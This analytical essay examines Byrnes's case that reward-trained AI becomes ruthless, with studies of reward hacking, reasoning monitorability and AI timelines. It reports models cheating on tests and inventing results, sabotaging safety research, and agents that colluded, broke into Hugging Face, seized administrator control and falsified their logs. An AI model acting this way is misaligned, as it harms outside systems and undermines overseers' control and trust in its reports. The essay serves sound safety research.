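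Silver and Sutton's plan for agents that learn from experience is meant to correct such mistakes by letting users' complaints change the reward. In the title of a reply, Byrnes says their plan "has an unsolved technical alignment problem", and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* refers readers to that reply for why the obvious remedies fail. By his general argument, if complaints lower the reward of their health assistant, it can earn more reward by giving good advice, but also by discouraging people from complaining. Correction also comes only after a mistake has been made. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts that continuous feedback fixes many errors soon after they occur, but not when a system has already edited its own reward function or sent a copy of itself elsewhere.

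This is a serious objection to their plan, but less serious if the assistant can only give advice than if it controls money or computers. The objection also assumes that the agent becomes good at long-term planning before its developers have learned from the smaller tricks of weaker versions.

### Why he worries about language models too

Byrnes thinks the niceness of present language models is mostly genuine. He distinguishes three types of behaviour: niceness that lasts when circumstances change, niceness that lasts only until there is a chance to gain by betrayal, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Human writing contains much more of the first type than the second, and pretraining copies that ratio. Preference tuning removes most of the third type but can't separate the first two, so their ratio stays the same. Training on checkable rewards selects for success by any means,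 which he thinks makes betrayal more common. Better-designed tasks would reduce the damage, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

He thinks language models can become superintelligent only if consequentialism replaces imitation as their main source of ability, and that they would then lose what makes them safe. If he is right, the third claim is mostly about how developers train a system, and a language model trained with enough reinforcement learning could be as dangerous as the successor he expects.

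Byrnes estimates that about 99% of a language model's ability came from imitation in 2025, and supports this with invented figures for a difficult proof. An untrained network would have a $10^{-50}$ probability of producing the proof. Pretraining would raise that to 0.1%, preference tuning to 1%, and training on checkable rewards to 30%. Pretraining thus multiplies the probability by $10^{47}$, and all later training multiplies it by 300. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement.

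The figures describe reasonably well where ability comes from, but they are a poor measure of safety. In the tampering example, the reward had to overcome odds of only a million to one to change the model's behaviour almost completely. That is six factors of ten, which is small compared with 47. A model could get nearly all its knowledge from imitation while the reward still determined whether it was honest or cheated.

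There is also evidence that strong rewards make language models less capable rather than ruthless. When developers train a language model too hard to get high scores from a second model that has learned to rate answers, the language model may produce nonsense, such as one word repeated. Byrnes replies that this happens because today's reinforcement learning is weak, and that a brain-like system would use a much better algorithm to form intelligent plans. Nobody has discovered that algorithm, but training with checkable rewards has already improved language models, so strong rewards don't always lead to nonsense.

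### People learn from reward and are often kind

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since Byrnes himself attributes their competence to reinforcement learning, yet most of them aren't ruthless. A person can found a company and still look after a dying relative when nobody would know if they didn't.

Byrnes agrees, and his explanation is that the brain's reward function includes social instincts, which make it rewarding to be kind or to fit in, much as it is rewarding to eat when hungry. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he guesses that these instincts would take the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Working out what those lines are is one of his main research interests. He therefore thinks a solution probably exists, but he isn't certain, because raising a kind person might also require a human body and years among other people.

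A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought developers might not need to copy the instincts that make people trustworthy. People evolved to be trustworthy because others could often tell when they weren't, and untrustworthy people lost allies. Developers could select AIs for trustworthiness in the same way, and with better tools, since they can record everything an AI does, examine its network, and test it in invented situations.

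Whether penalties for cheating make an AI honest depends on how well it can predict when it will get caught. Suppose undetected cheating earns 1 point and detected cheating loses 50. Cheating then raises the expected score only if the chance of detection is below about 2%. An AI that can't judge that chance should learn to be honest everywhere, and honesty might become a habit, but one that judges it accurately should learn to cheat in the few situations where detection is unlikely enough. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be very good at judging this. He also argues that a ruthless planner could copy any honest strategy that works, so selection by results would never favour sincere honesty over a good pretence. If developers found a way to detect scheming inside the network and trained against it, they might only teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

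Humans learn from reward and many are kind, so learning from reward doesn't have to produce ruthlessness. But this doesn't show that an ordinary reward function would produce kindness, because evolution had a very long time to find ours. The human example is also less comforting if the AI will have great power. Many people who were kind to their friends have been cruel to their enemies, and Byrnes accepts that an AI could kill everyone without being a sociopath.

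### A successor could keep some imitation

Imitation and consequentialism may not be the only two explanations. Several commenters asked Byrnes how he knew there were no others. He answered that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This seems to conflict with his belief that researchers have missed a powerful and fairly simple algorithm for decades.

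Developers can also combine the two. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected that if systems like DeepMind's MuZero became important again, developers would probably build them with language models as a component. He thought preference tuning and methods for examining and controlling AI would still apply. Such a system would learn about the world partly from human writing, and might pick up some human habits too.

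A system that combines imitation with training on consequences might gradually lose what it learned by imitation. Byrnes argues that an AI that keeps learning for the equivalent of centuries would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If it kept whatever seemed right, its errors would build up. If it kept whatever achieved some objective, that objective would gradually replace everything it had learned from people.

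The commenter arguing with him suggested continuing to train the AI's character throughout. This answers the point about dilution, at least arithmetically. A fixed stock of human examples shrinks towards zero as a share of training when the AI learns from ever more of its own experience, but character training keeps its share if it makes up, say, one-tenth of every later round. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that this would keep AIs nice, but was less confident about superintelligence.

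But one-tenth of the training may not have one-tenth of the influence, because the other nine-tenths could reward breaking the same habits. Under the exponential formula, a permanent pull towards imitation can fail quite suddenly when a reward becomes large compared with it. A strong enough pull would keep the system safe, but it would also make the system less useful for discovering things people wouldn't have thought of. So the objection shows that a successor need not be free of imitation, but it leaves open how much imitation a developer could keep in a system meant to go far beyond human knowledge.

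### Safe motives need not be human ones

An AI might have very strange motives and still be safe, if it followed instructions, accepted correction and let people switch it off. Strange motives are dangerous only if they appear in situations that matter and lead the AI to seek power. Similarly, a program that sorts photographs may mistake a doctored picture of a cat for a lorry, which no person would do, and still be reliable on ordinary pictures.

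Byrnes accepts part of this, which is one reason he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He thinks a superintelligence could care about how it gets results as well as about the results themselves, but much depends on exactly what it wants. An AI that wanted its user to end up powerful might lock the user up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it could, and hand that power over later. If it instead wanted the user to remain in charge throughout, it would have a reason to accept correction now.

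A critic in the comments doubted that rules about conduct would carry over from one AI to the next. The critic argued that an AI that refused to commit murder might still build another AI without that refusal, whereas an AI that wanted more people to stay alive would make sure its successor wanted the same. Byrnes replied that wanting people to remain in charge at all times is also a wish about the world, so an AI could pass it on too.

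This makes the developers' task easier, because they wouldn't need to describe a good future in full, only to build an AI that leaves people able to change their minds. It is a strong answer to the argument that AI will be dangerous simply because its motives will be alien. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, who worries that ordinary rewards produce ruthlessness. Developers would still have to train the AI to accept correction, and rewarding it for doing so might teach it to accept correction only while it was too weak to refuse.

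Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by checkable rewards alone, with no pretraining, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model had so much of this training that it no longer reasoned in any recognisable language, and it still wasn't ruthless. A weaker sign would be reinforcement learning that produced answers a pretrained model had essentially no chance of giving. The first test needs a system as capable as a language model but built without human text, and no such system exists yet. Developers could reach the other two just by continuing to train language models on rewards.

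## What reinforcement-trained language models have shown so far

The closest available test of the third claim is what happened to language models when developers moved from preference tuning to much heavier reinforcement learning.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from December 2024, set out what to expect. Its author thought models trained only to imitate text were relatively safe, because they had no reason to plan ahead or lie strategically, and because people could read their reasoning. The author didn't object to preference tuning either, as long as it didn't make models much more capable. The post made three predictions about models rewarded for results:

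1. They would learn strategic behaviour, because training would now reward planning ahead.
2. People could no longer trust their written reasoning, because training would reward the result and not the honesty of the words that led to it.
3. Human ability would stop being an important mark, because these models would be solving problems rather than copying people.

In a footnote, the author said that language models already lied a lot, but that no one had yet seen one lie in pursuit of a long-term goal. The third prediction is about ability. Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence on the other two.

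### Cheating on tasks

*Reward hacking* is specification gaming that exploits a flaw in how a task is scored. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models did this when an honest solution was available. The tasks resembled a programmer's ordinary work, such as searching logs. Each model attempted 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks.

Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, started from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and R1-Zero cheated more in all four types of task. In one case, R1-Zero had to build and test a small prediction system. It submitted an empty file instead and made up plausible test results.

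This fits the first prediction but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was responsible, because R1-Zero also lacked the later training that teaches a model to behave well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had also trained with reinforcement learning, never cheated in these tests. Closing the loopholes cut cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without making the models worse at the tasks.

However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that commercial training prevents cheating only when the honest solution is manageable. If so, a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that a model won't cheat when it gets stuck.

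### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

Cheating on a coding test is much less serious than hurting someone, so the third claim would get more support if models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025, as Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). After learning to cheat in the company's coding environments, the Anthropic models sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers outside the company had no access to those environments, so several groups tried similar experiments on open models.

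Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and hinted at ways to cheat. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios that gave them chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that never learned to cheat, including those trained after the team had closed the loopholes, showed no such change. Reinforcement learning therefore caused the wider misbehaviour only when it rewarded cheating, at least in this model.

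Even rewarding cheating didn't always have this effect. Some runs used *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that hadn't. Since cheating was rewarded with or without this prompt, the difference probably came from what cheating meant in context. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad behaviour in general. Byrnes describes a different process, in which a system becomes ruthless because ruthlessness gets results.

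The team also tried to change that link in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view even when challenged, but its stated opinions were a poor guide to how later training would change it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen the documents.

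Other teams found that cheating spread less to other kinds of bad behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) described experiments at the UK AI Security Institute on four open models. The models often learned to cheat, but the effects on their other behaviour varied a lot. One version of Olmo 7B framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials but tried to disrupt a monitoring system in only 4%. In one set-up, GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the four, became significantly better behaved.

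In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating led to essentially no other kinds of misbehaviour. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide variety of coding tasks and let the models discover the loopholes for themselves. Both learned to cheat, and sometimes cheated on unfamiliar tasks, but they scored about the same as before on tests of sabotage, deception and similar behaviour. The researchers also tried telling a model during training that cheating was evil, but disobeying that instruction didn't make it behave worse in other ways.

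In new environments, these models often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. That looks more like a collection of learned tricks than a ruthless drive for reward, though Yudelson and Ivanov warn that the training may have been too weak to produce such a drive. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach language models to cheat, but whether cheating leads to anything worse depends on details that researchers don't yet understand.

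### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case happened outside these controlled studies. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

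Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer mark these tasks as passed. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. They also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

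The agents planned over several days, divided up the work and tried to deceive the scorer. This goes well beyond the lies that the 2024 warning's author had seen, and is what we would expect from the first prediction. But the agents' aims seem to have stayed within the test. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is only partly reassuring, because Byrnes worries about indifference to other people, which doesn't require malice. On the other hand, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is odd behaviour for a system that cares only about its own reward.

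OpenAI's review of the models' training is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning than the attack is. Cheating and attempts to get around the limits of the computer environment became more common over the training runs behind these models. In one case, an agent had to make a change that its tools didn't allow. It gave itself administrator control, made the change and received a positive reward. Throughout one run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about equally common, but the more serious cases rose sharply.

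This evidence comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training or check the claims in OpenAI's report. Its three investigators spent six days at the company and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material.

### How much written reasoning reveals

The second prediction, that people could no longer trust a model's reasoning, has been only partly right. OpenAI says the agents in the July incident wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. It also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for, but it could hardly have done so if the reasoning had revealed nothing.

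In Thaman's tests, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit reason for the shortcut, often one that made cheating sound like ordinary problem-solving. R1-Zero, for example, described inventing its test results as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". A monitor that compared this reason with the model's actions could catch the cheating, but one that looked for admissions of guilt might miss it. Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, but they never saw Kimi K2.5 state that it was going to cheat.

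Training can make a model's written reasoning less honest. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B with a KL penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. It learned to cheat while writing as if it were solving the problem properly. Without the penalty, it was more likely to reason openly about cheating. Perhaps the penalty preserved the usual style of reasoning while the reward changed what the model did. If so, a measure meant to keep a model close to what it learned by imitation can make its misbehaviour harder to see.

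Developers may be able to repair some of this damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to increase the *mutual information* between their reasoning and their output. For a given question, this is

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

where $C$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is the output, $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the output is, and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after someone has read the reasoning. Suppose a model cheats half the time, and we only want to know whether it cheated. We start with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always reveals the answer, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning is the same whether or not the model cheats, it is 0. If it lets us guess correctly 90% of the time in both cases, it is about 0.53 bits.

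The method reversed most or all of the loss in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing. It also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in models that had no such loss. The monitors' improved accuracy is better evidence of readable reasoning than mutual information is, because a private code could carry just as much information as plain English.

None of these results measures how much a typical reinforcement run changes a commercial model's reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a suitable design, with three fixed monitors assessing each model before and after training. A company could apply the same monitors to copies saved throughout a long run. It would then learn, before the model did anything serious, whether the reasoning was becoming less revealing.

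### How well developers can correct it

Models mostly cooperate in ordinary use, and the July test was unusual because OpenAI had removed several safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that its customers use, and their tendency to break into outside systems fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that current models respond to instructions about limits, but it doesn't show that they would obey those limits without the instructions.

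In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten, and they also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, though the humans couldn't revise theirs after seeing results.

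The same approach worked on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So a small amount of well-chosen training can correct a lot of known misbehaviour. However, the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

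Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is what the 2024 warning was about. Jose and Stastny give some reason to doubt it, citing an OpenAI study in which the benefits of early alignment training often disappeared after a model was trained to reason. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead restricted the directions in which reinforcement learning could change the network. This delayed cheating on mathematics problems.

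Developers can also correct only the failures they notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AIs detect, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't safe. Noticing a problem may not be enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

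### Separating the possible causes

Several things changed between the chatbots of 2023 and the agents of 2026 as well as reinforcement learning. The models became more capable, worked for longer without supervision, and faced complicated tasks that developers sometimes set up badly. The July incident involved all of these. A weaker model couldn't have broken into Hugging Face. Agents were more likely to join the others when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and most of the tasks they discussed were ones no model had ever solved.

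Greater capability might explain much of the cheating. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that cheating results when capable models pursue imperfect measures of success, whatever the details of their training. But an internal research model was mainly responsible for the July attack, and OpenAI says it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference in their roles, though models of similar size can differ in ability.

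An experiment could separate these causes by starting with several copies of one pretrained network:

| Copy | Training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| A | Imitation of honest solutions | How a capable imitator behaves |
| B | Reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed | Whether reinforcement learning is enough by itself |
| C | Reinforcement learning with loopholes left open | Whether the model has to earn rewards for cheating |

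The researchers would train all three until they were equally good at the tasks, then give them the same preference tuning, tools and working time. The final test would include impossible tasks. If B cheated more than A, differences in ability or a faulty test could not explain it. Jose and Stastny have compared something like B and C. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero allow a rough comparison of A and C, but they were not matched for ability or later training.

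Companies could get some of this evidence by giving the same test to copies of their existing models saved at different stages of training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement runs.

### Systems that never learned from human text

Some of these findings would probably apply to a successor trained without human text. Reward hacking would, because it doesn't depend on language. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that researchers already recognised the problem in older reinforcement learning, and the program that paused Tetris forever wasn't trained on any text.

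If cheating leads to other misbehaviour because human writing links cheating with bad character, that spread might not carry over to a system that had never read human writing. Such a system could still become ruthless in the way Byrnes expects, and telling it that cheating was acceptable in this case would be unlikely to help.

The reassuring findings are the least likely to carry over to a system trained entirely on its own experience. People can read a language model's reasoning because the model learned to write from people, but such a system might reason in a form that nobody understands. Many of the corrections also depend on what a model learned in pretraining. About three-quarters of the methods that Chen's automated researchers proposed trained the model on its own answers, which works when the model can already give honest and harmless answers some of the time. A system that had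 learned only from rewards might have no such answers to train on.

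## How soon, how suddenly and with how much computing power

Researchers would have more time to find other ways of correcting a successor to language models if it were far off, or if it improved slowly once it appeared. People who doubt language models often assume that it is far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it isn't necessarily far off.

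### What Lindy's law predicts

Alexander relies on *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He applies it to the wait for the next big advance in AI. If $s$ years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, the chance that the next one comes within $t$ years is

$$P=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so the share of the gap that has passed is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the last advance was $s$ years ago, the next one comes within $t$ years if the whole gap is shorter than $s+t$ years, so that more than $s/(s+t)$ of it has passed. The chance of this is $1-s/(s+t)$, or $t/(s+t)$.

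By 2026, nine years had passed since the transformer, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally big advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and counting from then gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He thinks even someone who believes AGI needs another advance of this size should allow a 25% chance that the advance will come in the next three to five years, which is about when many believers in language models expect AGI.

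The answer depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. Alexander does the calculation for two of the landmarks on his list, but the formula works just as well for the others:

| Last advance of the same size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Preference tuning (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
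| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander suggests picturing AI designs as a family tree and asking how far back AGI and language models would share an ancestor. LeCun's proposal would branch off at the transformer. Byrnes favours a system outside deep learning, which might branch off before 2010, in which case the wait could be much longer. Alexander expects AGI to use deep learning because he thinks it is a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. Byrnes doubts this, so someone who expects Byrnes's design can't assume that the three-to-five-year figure applies.

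The rule has a fairly good record, partly because its predictions are so broad. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes how the astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same reasoning to predict how long 44 Broadway plays would run. Gott gave a 95% range for each play, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within it. His method gives a range of 12 weeks to 351 years for the wait until the next advance as big as the transformer.

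Such predictions can be right as often as their stated probabilities imply and still be poor. Ord gives the example of guessing that everyone will live as long again as they already have. Half of the guesses would be too high and half too low, but you would also expect a week-old baby to die within a week and a 90-year-old to reach 180. The rule also spreads probability thinly over a wide range of dates. Byrnes's estimate for the successor is 5 to 25 years, and the formula gives that window at most a 38% chance, whatever start date is used.

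Gott's derivation also assumes that we know nothing else. As Ord points out, information about similar waits should change the estimate, and Alexander's list contains some. It has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, followed by gaps of seven, five and two years. The gaps seem to be shrinking, though perhaps only because recent advances look bigger now than they will in fifty years. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander presents Lindy's law as a default for "true ignorance" and says it's better to understand the process if you can.

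Ord shows that it can be reasonable to predict a longer wait after each year without an advance. If researchers make such advances at a steady but unknown rate, each year without one is evidence that the rate is low, so the estimated wait should grow even though research is going no worse than before.

The number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, however, so the rate probably isn't steady. If it rises in proportion to the time since the last advance, Ord's equations imply that the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is roughly $\left(\frac{s}{s+t}\right)^2$, where $s$ is the number of years since that advance. The median wait for an advance as big as the transformer then falls from nine years to 3.7. Alexander makes the same point without the calculation and calls Lindy's law a "useful upper bound". Calling it an upper bound is too strong, because the wait could be longer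 if the easy ideas run out faster than new researchers arrive. He thinks these two effects usually cancel out, but his claim is about other fields.

An advance as big as the transformer also might not be the one that AGI needs. If only half of such advances would supply what language models lack, the chance of getting a suitable one within three years falls from 25% to about 13%. Developers would then need time to make it work. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks the next delay would be shorter, because most of those years went into scaling up and the data centres now exist. His argument is a good reply to people who treat "we need a new paradigm" as a reason to stop worrying, but a much weaker reason to believe any particular date.

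### Taking over where language models stop

Alexander's second argument, which doesn't use Lindy's law, is that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning extra computing power into better results. While language models still improve with scale, large companies don't need to risk trying anything else. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out proposals they already have. One of these would work, and progress would resume from the point where language models stopped, at about the same speed. In that case, the best way to forecast AI is to extend the current trend, even if something other than language models continues it.

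Alexander describes the history of the airspeed record in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, and it partly supports his view. When propellers reached their limit, turbojets took over, and the record kept rising through several generations of engine. But it has been stuck at about 3,500 km/h since the last generation reached its limit, because nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

Alexander's second argument is stronger if language models stall than if they hit a ceiling. A company would notice if its models stopped improving. With a ceiling, the models might keep getting better at mathematics and programming but never learn to run a business. Their scores would keep rising, so nothing would force the company to look elsewhere, and it might spend many years improving the wrong kind of system. The estimate of "a few months" also depends on a working idea already being among the proposals.

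Byrnes expects the successor to language models to start far below their level, because it would have to learn everything for itself, and then to pass them quickly. Someone who extended the trend in language models wouldn't predict its arrival or how fast it would improve.

### Whether AI will find it

The search may go faster if AI does some of the work. METR's review of Anthropic found that test scores were rising about twice as fast as before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If research is now going twice as fast as before, then without the AI it would be going at only about 1.2 times the old pace. METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough,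 but thought none of them could have sustained the speed-up for so long.

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR also said that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a similar division of labour across the industry, in which AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

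AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what such a process would require. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot A$ the rate at which they improve, and $C$ the capability of the AI. Progress keeps accelerating, without any more people or chips, if

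$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term allows for past discoveries making new ones easier or harder to find. The product after it represents the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make a better AI, which then helps find better algorithms.

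Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% improvement in the algorithms makes the AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is $0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so progress gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips. If each 1% gain in capability sped up research by 1.6% instead, the total would be 1.2 and progress would keep accelerating.

To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, but they think it has been rising. Companies publish too little about their research for anyone to be confident of either number. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*,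 published in World Commerce Review, calculates that a loop just above the threshold could still take many decades to have an obvious effect on output.

AI also helps more with some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking a result takes little computing power, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of computing power to test. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one of them to a tenth of what it was. The total falls to 55% of its original level. Even if that part needed no computing power at all, the total would only halve. This could produce a burst of progress that ends when the part AI hasn't improved uses most of the remaining computing power.

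虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese review of recursive self-improvement, reports that most agents on a test called AI4AI-Bench leave the core learning algorithm alone. This is some evidence that AI neglects the part most relevant to a successor to language models. The review also describes a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. A self-sustaining loop would need the later versions to be better at making improvements, and nobody has shown that they were.

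In elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea that an AI will magically start producing ever better AIs by itself nonsense. He argues that it would also have to expand its hardware and pass demanding tests in the real world. The need for more hardware is a serious obstacle for language models that depend on huge data centres, but it would matter less for a successor that could train on ten chips.

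Finding a successor to language models would take a kind of judgement they still lack. Someone has to notice that a small, unimpressive experiment is worth pursuing, and it may take years to find out whether they were right. But once a person has had the main idea, much of the remaining work might be programming and testing, which agents already do well. Byrnes estimates that the remaining work would take at most 30 person-years. A thousand agents working at human speed could finish that in 11 days if they could divide it perfectly. They couldn't, but language models could still make the successor arrive more suddenly.

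With agents helping, the arrival date also depends less on Byrnes's low estimate being right. If the last stretch took 3,000 person-years, the same thousand agents would need at least three years, and ten thousand would need a few months. If METR is even roughly right, language models are already far more useful to research than the search engines Byrnes compares them to.

### How sudden the change would be

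Byrnes expects superintelligence at most two years after people start taking the successor seriously. The commenter who debated this with him accepts that a large paradigm shift might speed up progress, but thinks a weaker version of the new method would come first. Developers could combine that version with language models, so it would initially be one more improvement to existing products. Someone with a huge data centre could use a less efficient version of the method to automate much of AI research long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

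Another commenter added that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separate improvements. On this view, engineers should be able to benefit from some of them before finding the rest. But engineers may not find them in the order evolution did. If you copied a modern steam engine one part at a time, it might not run until you added the last part, even though its inventors started with simpler engines that worked.

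Byrnes agrees that the new approach will go through bad versions, and says it already has, since people have been working on the brain's algorithm for decades. But he claims it won't do anything impressive that language models can't until it is nearly finished.

Byrnes challenges people who expect gradual progress to name something that would hold the system back for years after it became impressive. The first commenter answers that an early version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain to learn the same things, and that closing that gap would take time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that language-model algorithms become between 3 and 10 times as efficient each year. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take three to six years. Early progress on a new method might be faster, because nobody would have made the easy improvements yet, and AI researchers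 could speed it up further. Still, inefficiency is a plausible obstacle of the kind Byrnes says he can't see.

Developers could also make the change more gradual by training a brain-like system to imitate people. Although people learn from far less text than language models do, developers could train the system on a vast amount of human writing and get useful results while its own way of learning was still poor. Byrnes thinks this would do more harm than good. He imagines giving a woman called Alice a brain module that makes her repeat whatever she hears people say in similar situations. She would probably understand less, because she would no longer stop to ask what they meant.

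Alice is a poor model for how developers would build the system, since they could train it on human text first and reduce the influence of imitation later. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and its successor dropped the human games. Byrnes also replies that a system relying on imitation would be no better than a language model, so it wouldn't yet count as the start of the new paradigm. But his estimate then leaves out years in which people could be using and studying a system much like the dangerous one.

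He also compares today's language models to earlier Go programs, which played quite well before AlphaGo overtook them with a new method. The first commenter pointed out that if the comparison holds, language models should be able to do a large share of human work before their successor arrives. The world would by then have changed a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with a superintelligence appearing in a world much like ours.

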